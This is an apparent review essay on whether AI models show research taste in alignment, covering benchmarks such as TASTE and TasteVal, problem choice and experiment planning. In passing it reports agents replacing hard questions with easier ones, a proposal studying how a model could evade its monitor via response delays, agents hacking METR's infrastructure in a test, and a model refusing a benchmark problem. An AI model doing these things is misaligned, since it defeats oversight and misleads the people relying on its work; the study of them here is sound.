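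This reply seems good when a result on the easier problem would change what researchers do about the harder one. Tractability is then a virtue, provided the team can say in advance which result would have that effect. If no result would, Wentworth's complaint still holds. Kuhn likewise warned that a paradigm can cut researchers off from socially important problems that they cannot state as puzzles.

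### What a model would learn to choose

A model that learns research from published papers learns which problems people chose and managed to publish on. If Wentworth is right, the alignment literature overrepresents tractable problems. Failed attempts at hard problems are seldom published, so the model also sees few examples of people working on them. Rewarding the model for predicting citations or acceptance would strengthen the bias toward tractable problems. The literature includes critics such as Wentworth, so a model can probably state this objection, but it may still choose the same kinds of problems.

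No one has measured this for alignment, but *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) measured it for science in general. Tang and Yang generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas, using five language models and five ways of prompting or organising agents. They gave each agent five related papers to start from and told it to be novel. They then turned every idea into a vector representing its meaning and measured the distances between vectors. Two AI ideas in the same area were 0.554 apart on average, compared with 0.599 for human papers. The AI ideas were also closer to the starting papers, at a distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited the same starting papers.

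Agent Laboratory, one of the agent systems, prompts its models for ideas "unlike anything seen before". Its ideas moved furthest from the starting papers, at a distance of 0.382, but were also the most similar to one another. Asking for novelty may therefore lead every copy of an agent to similar new ideas. Four of the five models were small, though. Distance is also only a rough measure of value, because a good problem can be close to existing work, so the result supports the worry that agents will choose similar problems more than the worry that they will choose bad ones.

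*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes a claim closer to Wentworth's, that current systems favour problems that are measurable, rich in data and suited to benchmarks. If an agent chooses alignment problems poorly, the cause could be the model or the literature. The forum post *Automated AI R and D and AI alignment* suggests distinguishing the two by comparing the model's performance on other scientific tasks, and its writer suspects that both currently contribute.

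Delegation could also make people worse at choosing problems. According to *Research with AI Agents* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao warns that when AI can answer questions of any difficulty on request, researchers lose their feel for which ones are hard. The few far-reaching questions, which people still have to identify, then become harder to recognize.

### AI systems that chose their own questions

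No published experiment directly tests whether AI systems choose good alignment problems. The closest evidence comes from other subjects, and it is recent.

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, gave a coding agent a broad area in one or two sentences and let it do the rest, from choosing a question to revising the paper. The agent had to write at least a dozen candidate questions and check each one, for example by asking whether the answer followed from the definitions and which decision each possible answer would change. It then scored the candidates and picked one. Fujimura reported all five runs, which produced 77 candidates and five finished papers without any research advice from people.

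Although no agent could see another's work, a satellite dataset called AlphaEarth came up in all five runs and featured in four of the chosen studies. AI reviewers from two companies gave the papers average novelty scores of 3.0 and 2.2 out of 5. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. No person has evaluated the papers yet.

Fujimura's 13 development runs show how much the human instructions mattered to the choice of problem. When the instructions named computer science as the field, one agent devoted seven of its 15 candidates to compression, storage and caching, apparently because its own instructions limited those resources. After Fujimura removed the field and added a sentence about societal problems, 14 of 15 candidates concerned society. In another run, the instructions named future research agents as the readers, and Claude Opus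 5.5 chose to study whether AI agents check their work less when results support their hypothesis, a question that would fit well in alignment research. Other parts of the instructions also changed between runs, so these are not controlled comparisons.

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six frontier models seven new papers on language processing and asked for small experiments that might open a research direction. Of the experiments that ran, AI reviewers judged that 66% built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims and 5% opened a new direction. About 44% of all proposals matched lists of obvious follow-ups that models had written from the paper alone. For one paper, the four larger models, each working once alone and once as a team, all listed the same experiment first. But the models differed a great deal, with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposing two thirds of the experiments that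 reviewers considered both non-obvious and more than a check of the paper. Kanke had no human comparison, and people given a new paper might also propose mostly obvious follow-ups.

The best counterexample comes from physics. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory where people supplied an apparatus for controlling quantum spins in diamond and asked for a mathematically substantial question about it. An AI agent acting as lead scientist rejected 75 proposals over about 30 hours because they were already known, illogical, insignificant or impossible to test. The proposals were repetitive here too, and 52 of 56 fresh proposals used recurring ideas. When a managing agent banned those ideas, the next nine proposals covered seven new directions.

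The lead agent then went back to a rejected idea, explained what was wrong with it and had other agents reformulate it. The resulting question was how few calibration measurements are enough to predict the spins' response to any sequence of up to L microwave pulses. The proposal gave an upper limit of 8L² + 6L + 1. The lead agent proved that L² + 1 measurements are necessary and sufficient, which for three pulses cuts the number from 91 to 10. It also rejected the first experimental design, because ordinary interpolation would have predicted the same readings, so a positive result would not have supported the new law.

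So AI agents can reframe a problem and ask what a result would show, at least in this one project. The agents had an advantage that alignment researchers often lack, because they could prove the theorem and then test its predictions on the apparatus. Mathematics offers a similar advantage. In *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, Chen and Jiang (2026) had an agent pose 665 problems in differential geometry for people to check. But an agent that proposes a definition of deception can't prove in the same way that the definition covers what people fear.

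### Who chose the problem inside AI companies

Reports from AI companies need careful reading, because a model can produce an impressive result on a problem that a person chose. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview internally, Anthropic staff claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. In others, the full timeline made it unclear who deserved the credit.

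Anthropic says that its focus on positive claims creates some selection bias. Checking only claimed successes could expose exaggerated credit but would miss good ideas that nobody had credited to the model. The finding also concerns a model from April 2026, and newer models may do better. In a survey of 18 staff, taste was among the reported weaknesses compared with human researchers.

Later reports describe much more delegation, but of the same kind. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation in mid-August 2026, and says people still set research priorities. That September, OpenAI announced an automated research intern, which it defined as a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction" (quoted in Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’*, 2026). Kanke cites an earlier assessment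 in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that any of four leading developers relied on agents to set research agendas. Companies might keep these decisions with people out of caution, so the lack of delegation here is only weak evidence that models would choose badly.

People also chose the problem and how to score it in the main experiments with automated alignment researchers. Studies in which models rate ready-made proposals test a different skill from choosing a problem. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) offers some evidence of what human framing adds. When research agents built benchmarks, a detailed human specification with selected source material made the benchmarks substantially harder for other models, but a one-sentence statement of intent made little difference. The paper describes deciding which problems are meaningful as a judgement that "we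 do not yet know how to delegate".

Giving AI agents a good question isn't always enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days, thousands of dollars of computing and the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering and proposed directions much like those of the human researchers. But they tested their hypotheses on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets and gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours. In effect, they replaced the questions with easier ones, which is what Wentworth accuses people of doing. The original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6.

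Their method could be adapted to test problem choice in alignment. Agents would start from a research team's original vague concern instead of its finished question, and independent experts would compare the agents' questions with the team's without knowing which were which. Researchers would then have to pursue both sets of questions until they could tell which was more informative about the concern, and that could take years.

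## Judging which research proposals are promising

A mentor choosing two projects from forty proposals has to recognise good questions but doesn't have to come up with them. This skill is narrower than choosing a problem from scratch and much quicker to test. But a model's choice between two proposals is hard to grade, because the grader has to know which was better and usually nobody has carried out either one.

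*TASTE* (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation; Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses the preferences of experienced researchers as the answer key. It consists of 92 pairs of proposals for experimental alignment research. A model reads both proposals in a pair and predicts which one a researcher scored higher. TASTE doesn't cover theoretical work, for which Anthropic has a separate Conceptual Reasoning Index.

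### How TASTE works

A model wrote all the proposals being judged. Baig and colleagues started from 93 other proposals, which researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these pitches. One question asked why defences score well against known attacks in tests but fail against new ones in real use. Baig and colleagues discarded weak questions and added some of their own, which left them with 45.

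Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automated filtering cut these to three per question, or 135 in all. One is about whether a model working inside a monitoring system could learn to evade that system from side effects such as response delays. The filters favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones. Baig and colleagues thought this raised quality but lowered novelty, so TASTE may contain few really original ideas for a judge to recognise.

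Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals. For each question, four of them scored three proposals from 1 (typical language-model output) to 5 (as good as an experienced full-time researcher's). They spent 90 minutes on 15 proposals and an hour discussing their disagreements in pairs, or about ten minutes per proposal in all, and revised their scores. Almost half of the 1,071 overall scores were ones and twos, and only 20 were fives.

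Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. These rules left 166 pairs, but a single proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. The two proposals answer different questions in 74 of these pairs and the same question in 18.

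Baig and colleagues estimated how well people would do by comparing each answer with the scores of outside researchers, meaning those who had not discussed the proposals with the person whose scores set the answer. Suppose that person gave proposal P a 4 and proposal Q a 2. Baig and colleagues then drew one outside score for each proposal, possibly from different people. A 3 for P and a 2 for Q counted as agreement, the reverse counted as disagreement, and they excluded ties. By this method, people agreed with the answer key 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where the same outside researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%.

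### Scores close to guessing

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, nearly all at their highest available reasoning effort. Claude Fable 5 came first with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, although both were among the strongest models of the time on general tests of AI agents.

A model that flipped a coin would score 50% on average. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in its score, would be

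$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 0.052$$

or about 5 points. Fable 5's score is therefore 1.9 standard errors above chance, which would be weak evidence of skill even if it were the only model in the test. It was the best of 19. If 19 models all guessed independently, the best of them would score about 60% on average. The actual scores average 52% and have a standard deviation of 5.1 points, almost exactly what guessing would produce. Real models tend to make similar choices, so this comparison is rough, but the ranking of models on TASTE means very little.

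The wording of the task also changed the ranking. In the main test, each model had to predict a particular researcher's score. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgement instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5 stayed at 60%.

There are better reasons to think that Fable 5 has some skill. Its accuracy in the main test rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, though that gain is only about 11 pairs. When it scored proposals one at a time, its accuracy rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved with effort in both settings. On the 74 pairs from different questions, Fable 5 reached 69% when it was shown the original questions. That is more than three standard errors above chance, which is much harder to attribute to luck. With the questions hidden, it scored 61% on the same pairs.

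People scored 17 points higher than Fable 5. Allowing for random error in both scores, the standard error of that gap is about 7 points, so noise alone would not readily explain it. But this calculation treats the pairs as independent, and four proposals appear in ten pairs each. On the 52 pairs without those proposals, people scored about 70% and Fable 5 scored 62%, a gap that random error could easily produce with so few pairs. The evidence that experienced researchers beat the best model therefore depends heavily on four proposals. The gap between people and a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 44% on the smaller set, remains large.

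### Where the models go wrong

Some models were sensitive to the order of the proposals, and swapping them changed the most sensitive model's stated probability by an average of 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, so a preference for whichever proposal came first could not affect the score directly. Even so, the models that were most sensitive to order tended to be the least accurate. Part of this sensitivity is inconsistency between repeated answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's probabilities moved by 24 points when the order changed, but also by 19 points when it answered the same question again. For Fable 5, both figures were 4 points.

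Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, even though the instructions said that all the proposals did this well enough and that judges should concentrate on the ideas. When two proposals shared a question, 42% of the models' written justifications rested mainly on the fit to that question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the shared-question pairs by 17 percentage points on average. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 31% to 47%, which is about chance, while people agreed with the answer key on 82% of such pairs. All these figures are shaky because there are only 18 shared-question pairs.

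A further analysis suggests that models and researchers favor different qualities in a proposal. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable and which was more novel. The models' overall preferences closely followed their own ratings of importance, with correlations from 0.56 to 0.83, but those ratings barely predicted researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). The models' novelty ratings predicted researchers' preferences fairly well (0.36 to 0.51) but were almost unrelated to the models' own preferences. It seems the models could often identify the newer idea but gave novelty little weight. If a good judge should reward novelty, that might be easier to correct than an inability to recognize it.

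### How little researchers agreed at first

Before any discussion or filtering, when two human researchers each had a preference between two proposals, they agreed 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The table shows how often a researcher's preference matched those of people outside the discussion.

| Confidence of the researcher | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
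| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It helped only when a researcher was strongly confident afterwards, which was the case in 65 of the 353 comparisons. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so discussion seems to have added something beyond averaging. This may be because discussion helps people learn when their own judgement is reliable. Also requiring a two-point gap raised agreement to 83% for proposals that shared a question, though this was based on only 18 pairs.

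The 77% figure comes from pairs on which one researcher was sure and saw a large difference. The filters didn't use the other researchers' judgments, so the agreement is real. But the figure doesn't show how well experts judge an ordinary pair of proposals.

On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement, the NeurIPS peer-review committees that Leike cited scored 39%. TASTE's researchers scored 6% before discussion and filtering, and 54% on the filtered pairs. The comparison suggests that quick opinions on short proposals contain very little shared judgement. It doesn't prove that alignment researchers have unusually divergent taste, because the conference reviewers had finished papers and more time.

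Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 classify the main cause of each of 129 disagreements.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about earlier work | 9% |
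| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered its question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

More time and clearer writing could remove many of the misreadings and gaps in knowledge. The disagreements in the top two rows, 44% of the total, are harder to resolve. In one discussion, a researcher defended a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step. The other researcher thought it lacked novelty and preferred a different proposal. They understood each other, but neither changed their first choice.

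If two researchers disagree about whether a technique generalises, an experiment could in principle settle the question, but no experiment can settle how heavily they should weigh novelty against tractability. In a mature field, a shared paradigm would partly determine that weighting for them.

### What agreement with experts can show

A simple calculation shows how disagreement among experts limits a benchmark. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher identifies it with probability q, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

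$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If agreement A is 0.77, q is about 0.87. A perfect judge would score only 87% on TASTE, because the answer key would be wrong 13% of the time. By the same reasoning, Fable 5's 60% would mean it picks the better proposal about 64% of the time. At the original agreement of 53%, q is only 0.62, so experienced researchers would pick the better proposal less than two thirds of the time.

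The assumption of independence matters most here. If researchers share a mistaken belief about which techniques will work on future models, they will agree with each other and A will look just as good. Baig and colleagues report that all ten researchers came through two organisations and graded the proposals as if they were mentors choosing projects for the Anthropic Fellows Program. TASTE therefore measures taste within what Kuhn would call one school, and a researcher in agent foundations might see little value in any of the 50 proposals.

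One researcher set the answers for 38 of the test's 92 pairs, and another set 27, so a model could gain points by learning what those two people like. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' past ratings along with the scoring instructions, Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, while Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as a researcher's fondness for certain techniques. A higher score gained this way would be weak evidence that the model can recognise a promising idea.

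The benchmark is still useful. A model that matched these researchers' clear preferences as well as their colleagues do could replace some of the feedback they give, which is the use Baig and colleagues intend. A model that scores near chance can't yet do that. But its preferences might be no worse than the researchers', since a model with better taste than theirs would lose a point on every pair they got wrong.

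The only way to settle which preferences are better is to carry out the proposals and compare the results. With two fellows working on each for four months, all 50 would take 400 person-months. AI agents could do much of that work more cheaply, but someone would still have to decide which findings mattered more for safety.

There is some evidence that expert opinion before an experiment is a poor guide. Kanke cites two linked studies of research on language processing. Experts rated a model's ideas as more novel than human ones, but the model's advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues ran a small trial in which AI-written ideas did less well from the start. They entered two AI-written proposals, chosen from 40, in a real selection round for the fellowship without telling the selectors. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other came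 last, and nobody noticed that a model had written them.

### Citations as the answer key

Citations avoid the need for expert raters. Mahajan, Yilin and yix (2025), in *TastyBench*, measured taste as the ability to predict citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations. They counted each paper's citations over its first 15 months and fitted a straight line,

$$C(t) = a + bt$$

where C(t) is the number of citations after t months and the slope b is the citation velocity. A paper on this line that had 30 citations after five months and 90 after fifteen would have a velocity of six per month.

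Mahajan and colleagues began with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, all with at least 20 citations, and kept the 38 that proposed better algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. A model reduced each abstract to its core idea, leaving out the results. Another model compared the ideas in pairs and recommended which one of each pair to pursue. They calculated a ranking from these choices and correlated it with the ranking by citation velocity.

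Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, as did some weaker models. Telling them to choose the project that would gain citations fastest made no difference, and longer summaries of the methods, available for 25 of the papers, didn't help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when it could read the full introduction and methods, which often contain hints about how well the work turned out. Mahajan and colleagues treated that score as a rough lower bound for superhuman taste and concluded that the models fell short of it. They did not claim that the models were worse than people, since no people took the test.

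Citations are a weak standard for testing a model's judgement of research ideas, even in capabilities research. Mahajan and colleagues warn that citation velocity may reflect authors' prestige or access to computing power. Their sample also consists of published papers that had already attracted attention, so it can't show whether a model recognises ideas that will fail, as a mentor sorting through proposals must.

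Citation velocity has a further problem as a measure of alignment research because it favours methods that many other researchers can quickly reuse. Such reuse is a reasonable sign of progress when the aim is a better algorithm. But a study showing that a popular honesty test is misleading might matter more for safety than the test and still gain fewer citations.

### What researchers did next

Models' judgments can also be compared with those of the researchers who did the work. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gave models the aims and results of projects from 19 recent machine learning papers. For each project, the models chose between a next step that its researchers had recommended and a plausible one from a similar paper. There were 80 pairs, and each model saw every pair in both orders. Eight models, including Claude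 Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, chose the researchers' recommendation in both orders for 45% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from random choices.

Ten people in a pilot saw each pair in only one order, and 61% of their choices matched the authors'. Trehan and Chopra don't compare this directly with the models' scores because the procedures differed and people saw only 23 of the pairs. Still, the pilot doesn't suggest that people were far better at this task than the best models.

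Authors' plans are also a doubtful standard. They may reflect the equipment and skills a team already has, and Trehan and Chopra do not treat them as correct answers. A program with no research taste would have matched the authors on 80% of pairs, more than any model did, by always picking the option worded most like the project description. The study does show that models share preferences that differ from the authors'. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models chose the other direction in both orders. The models often favoured scaling a method up or testing it more widely.

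*IdeaTaste* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole research communities. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the benchmark compares with papers from 2026. The proposals covered many of the same tasks and methods as the papers, but seldom the concrete approaches that researchers went on to use. Experts who rated proposals and papers without knowing their origin gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals that had no counterpart among the human papers, which suggests that these were generally not good ideas that people had missed. Compared with the human papers, the AI proposals as a whole were furthest behind in expected success and least behind in presentation, so a reviewer who relies on polish would probably overrate them. However, expected success is itself an expert's forecast, and the experts may have been wary of unfamiliar ideas.

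### Models released since August 2026

The newest model Baig and colleagues tested was Opus 5, from July 2026. The contents list of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, includes no TASTE evaluation, and scores for later models do not appear to be public. TASTE therefore can't show whether the gap has closed.

Kanke's October study gives some evidence about newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Each agent proposed five experiments based on new language-processing papers and ranked them before any had run. Other agents then attempted every experiment, and three AI auditors ranked the results by research value. Unlike TASTE's researchers, these auditors knew how the work had turned out.

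The experiment an agent ranked first was the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But choosing the experiment the agent had listed first, before ranking, worked about as well. The agent's ranking did 3 percentage points better (95% confidence interval −8 to 15), and the two methods picked the same experiment in 47% of cases.

Agents also tended to write their most obvious ideas first. Of the experiments that agents wrote first, 61% appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups, compared with 35% of those they wrote fifth. The auditors ranked obvious follow-ups higher too, so agents and auditors may match partly because language models share this preference. The agents knew that all five experiments would run, so they had little reason to choose carefully.

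## Planning the next experiment

After a team settles on a question, it still has to decide what to run first, what to compare the result with and when to abandon an idea. *TastyBench* calls this tactical taste, which covers designing experiments that distinguish between rival hypotheses and interpreting ambiguous results. Tactical taste is easier to test than the ability to rate whole research proposals, because someone can often run a planned experiment within hours and see the result.

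### Machine learning problems with a score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently models and human experts use experiments. Its eight open-ended problems cover subjects such as choosing training data, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the problems secret so that solutions can't leak into training data, but they published one example that isn't in the benchmark. In it, the researcher picks 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's cross-entropy loss, averaged over the languages. The raw pages include 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. The researcher could repeat the Zulu pages many times, filter out spam or change the order of the documents,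 and has to run experiments to find out which of these helps.

To keep coding skill from affecting the result, Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two roles. The researcher, who is the model or person being tested, describes experiments in words and never writes code. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each description and reports the numbers without interpreting them. If a description leaves out something important, the coding agent sends it back instead of filling the gap. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip for training AI models, or after 120 elapsed hours. The researcher sees scores on one set of data, but the final score comes from a separate hidden set.

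The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field beforehand, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept only the best attempt, whereas all six of a model's attempts at each problem counted towards its average.

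Their main measure is the compute multiplier:

$$m = \frac{\text{computing hours the expert needed to reach score } s}{\text{computing hours the model needed to reach score } s}$$

Here s is the final score of the worse attempt, and that attempt counts as having used its whole budget. If a model takes 20 hours to reach the expert's final score after 40 hours, m is 2. If the expert takes only 10 hours to reach the model's final score after 40 hours, m is 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine problems with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 and 1 average to 2. They first compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the result to the human scale.

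In the table, a final score of 0 means no better than a deliberately weak solution, and 1 means level with the best expert.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score | Experiments proposed per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 | 25 |
| Best expert attempt | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 49 |
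| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 | 85 |

Of these models, only Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of the experts, and its result covers seven problems because it refused one. The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier often varies by orders of magnitude between problems. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single figure. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months, compared with every 14 months before.

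Final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. A likely reason for the difference is that scores rise slowly late in an attempt, so a slightly better plan can reach the expert's final score many hours earlier. Opus 5.5 therefore saves a lot of computing time but doesn't end up far ahead. It also costs an average of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

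### How the models and the experts worked

Jaffe and Sherburn found that models were worse than experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human attempts they reviewed, the expert first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

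Suppose identical training runs give scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$$

so an apparent gain of 0.6 points from a new idea could easily be luck. With four runs of each version, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.35, and the same gain means rather more. On a TasteVal problem, later scores may expose the mistake, and the hidden data settles the result in any case. A mistaken claim that some change made a model more honest can last much longer if nobody repeats the work, which Navaie's pilot study suggests is common in alignment.

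The experts also tended to change one thing per experiment, and they cancelled more experiments, about five per attempt compared with between one and two for Opus 5.5. Fable 5.1 often put several training runs into one experiment and rarely cancelled an experiment except because of a bug. Yet both models reached good scores with about half as many experiments as the experts proposed, so these habits evidently didn't hurt their results much on problems of this kind.

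Part of planning is knowing which experiments aren't worth running because the result is predictable. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results in the same attempt. They divided each error by the average change between earlier scores. Always predicting the latest score gives an average error of 0.61, while randomness in training and scoring prevents any predictor from getting below about 0.21. The best models have closed about half the gap between those two errors. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of it by about October 2030.

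More thinking between experiments may also help. Jaffe and Sherburn ran a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep working during each experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions in advance, along with conditions for stopping an experiment. Its compute multiplier was 1.38 times that of the ordinary version, although the 95% interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no improvement.

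The solutions in TasteVal didn't require much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model search the literature for the ideas behind 540 final solutions from 18 models, and it found none with a newly invented component. The experts didn't invent any either. They combined published techniques in 72% of their final solutions, followed an existing recipe in 20% and substantially changed a technique in 8%. TasteVal therefore shows that models can plan well when good combinations of known methods are enough, but not whether models or experts would do better on a problem that needed a new method.

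### Taking the score away

Alignment researchers often have no score to guide them. Jaffe and Sherburn created a similar situation in machine learning. On four of the problems, they withheld the validation data and told the model that a hidden score existed, but not how they calculated it. The compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Claude Opus 4.5.

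Without the score, both models were roughly half as efficient, though with only four problems neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score, so nobody knows whether they would have lost as much efficiency without it.

Both models built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and its scores on that data often predicted the hidden score badly. Alignment researchers face the same task when they choose a proxy for an outcome they can't observe. Jaffe and Sherburn could check afterwards how well each test had matched the hidden target, because the target was an ordinary dataset, but nobody has a hidden score for whether an advanced model is safe.

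### Next steps in real research sessions

Benchmark problems are tidier than daily research. The test in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) used the company's researchers' sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent, from January to March 2026. The researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model did badly on a benchmark.

Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher took a detour that delayed the investigation. It gave Claude models the record up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could read how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Opus 4.6 won 55%, Opus 4.7 won 59%, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%.

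A model could score above 50% on this test without being better than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments at which the researcher had done badly. Suppose a model and a researcher each choose a good step 70% of the time, independently, and the judge splits ties evenly. When the researcher has chosen badly, the model wins whenever it chooses well and also wins half the ties:

$$0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$$

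When the researcher has chosen well, the model can at best tie, so it wins 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of the time. Two equally good researchers would therefore look very unequal in either sample.

Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like, and it also tested 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong. There, the models won only about 20% of the time. If research consisted only of these two kinds of moment, and Mythos Preview won 64% of one kind and 20% of the other, it would break even with the researchers when the share d of detours satisfied

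$$0.64d + 0.20(1-d) = 0.5$$

which gives a d of about 0.68. The model would be the better guide only if researchers were going astray more than two thirds of the time. Real sessions also include many unremarkable moments, which Anthropic didn't test, so this is only a rough guide. But it does show that the 64% figure is no evidence that models have overtaken researchers.

The judge is another source of doubt. It had the outcome of the researcher's choice, but nobody had carried out the model's suggestion, so the judge had to predict that result. Hindsight can also make a lucky suggestion look wise, as when a model suggests checking an obscure setting that turns out to have caused a crash, even though other causes were much likelier at the time. A Claude judge may also prefer the way Claude models write. The 20% result shows that the judge doesn't always favor Claude, but a milder bias could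 still have raised the scores.

The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, since every model was tested on the same moments and graded by the same kind of judge. It suggests that Claude models got better at avoiding the kinds of mistakes these researchers made. In most of the sessions Anthropic describes, there was a cause to find, such as whatever was crashing the training run, so the researchers could eventually tell whether they were on the right track, but researchers investigating whether a model is scheming may never be able to tell.

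METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also found that agents at AI companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to verify, as when reimplementing an existing program. They did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or a good model of an adversary. METR drew partly on eight open-ended challenges, which included hacking its own infrastructure, so its "strategic judgement" covers much more than research. The finding is also fairly old for this field, since METR's assessment of internal agents for its *Frontier Risk Report* covered the four weeks to 16 March 2026.

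Easy checking may not fully explain the uneven results. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* cites METR's speculation about why agents do better on MirrorCode, a set of precisely specified tasks, than on an older collection. Precise specifications may make the work easier to check. Companies may also already train their models on similar tasks, in which case some of the apparent weakness in judgement might reflect a lack of practice.

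### Predicting the missing half of an alignment paper

In alignment, planning the next experiment often means thinking of ways a striking result could be wrong. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it answer unrelated questions in misaligned ways about 20% of the time. Training on any code might have had this effect, so they trained another copy on secure code, which showed no misalignment. The training might also have just weakened the model's refusals, so they checked that it still refused harmful requests. An AI agent can easily run controls like these once somebody has thought of them.

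In July 2026, Roytburg tested whether models would propose the same follow-up experiments as alignment researchers had. Roytburg had Claude Opus 4.8 divide four recent papers into separate claims, then hide all but each paper's main finding. Seven models read what was left and proposed up to 64 further experiments. Each proposal had to specify what to change, what to measure and what the result would establish. Opus 4.8 then judged whether any proposal was essentially the same experiment as a hidden one. A proposal could match even if the model predicted the wrong result, but a shared theme wasn't enough.

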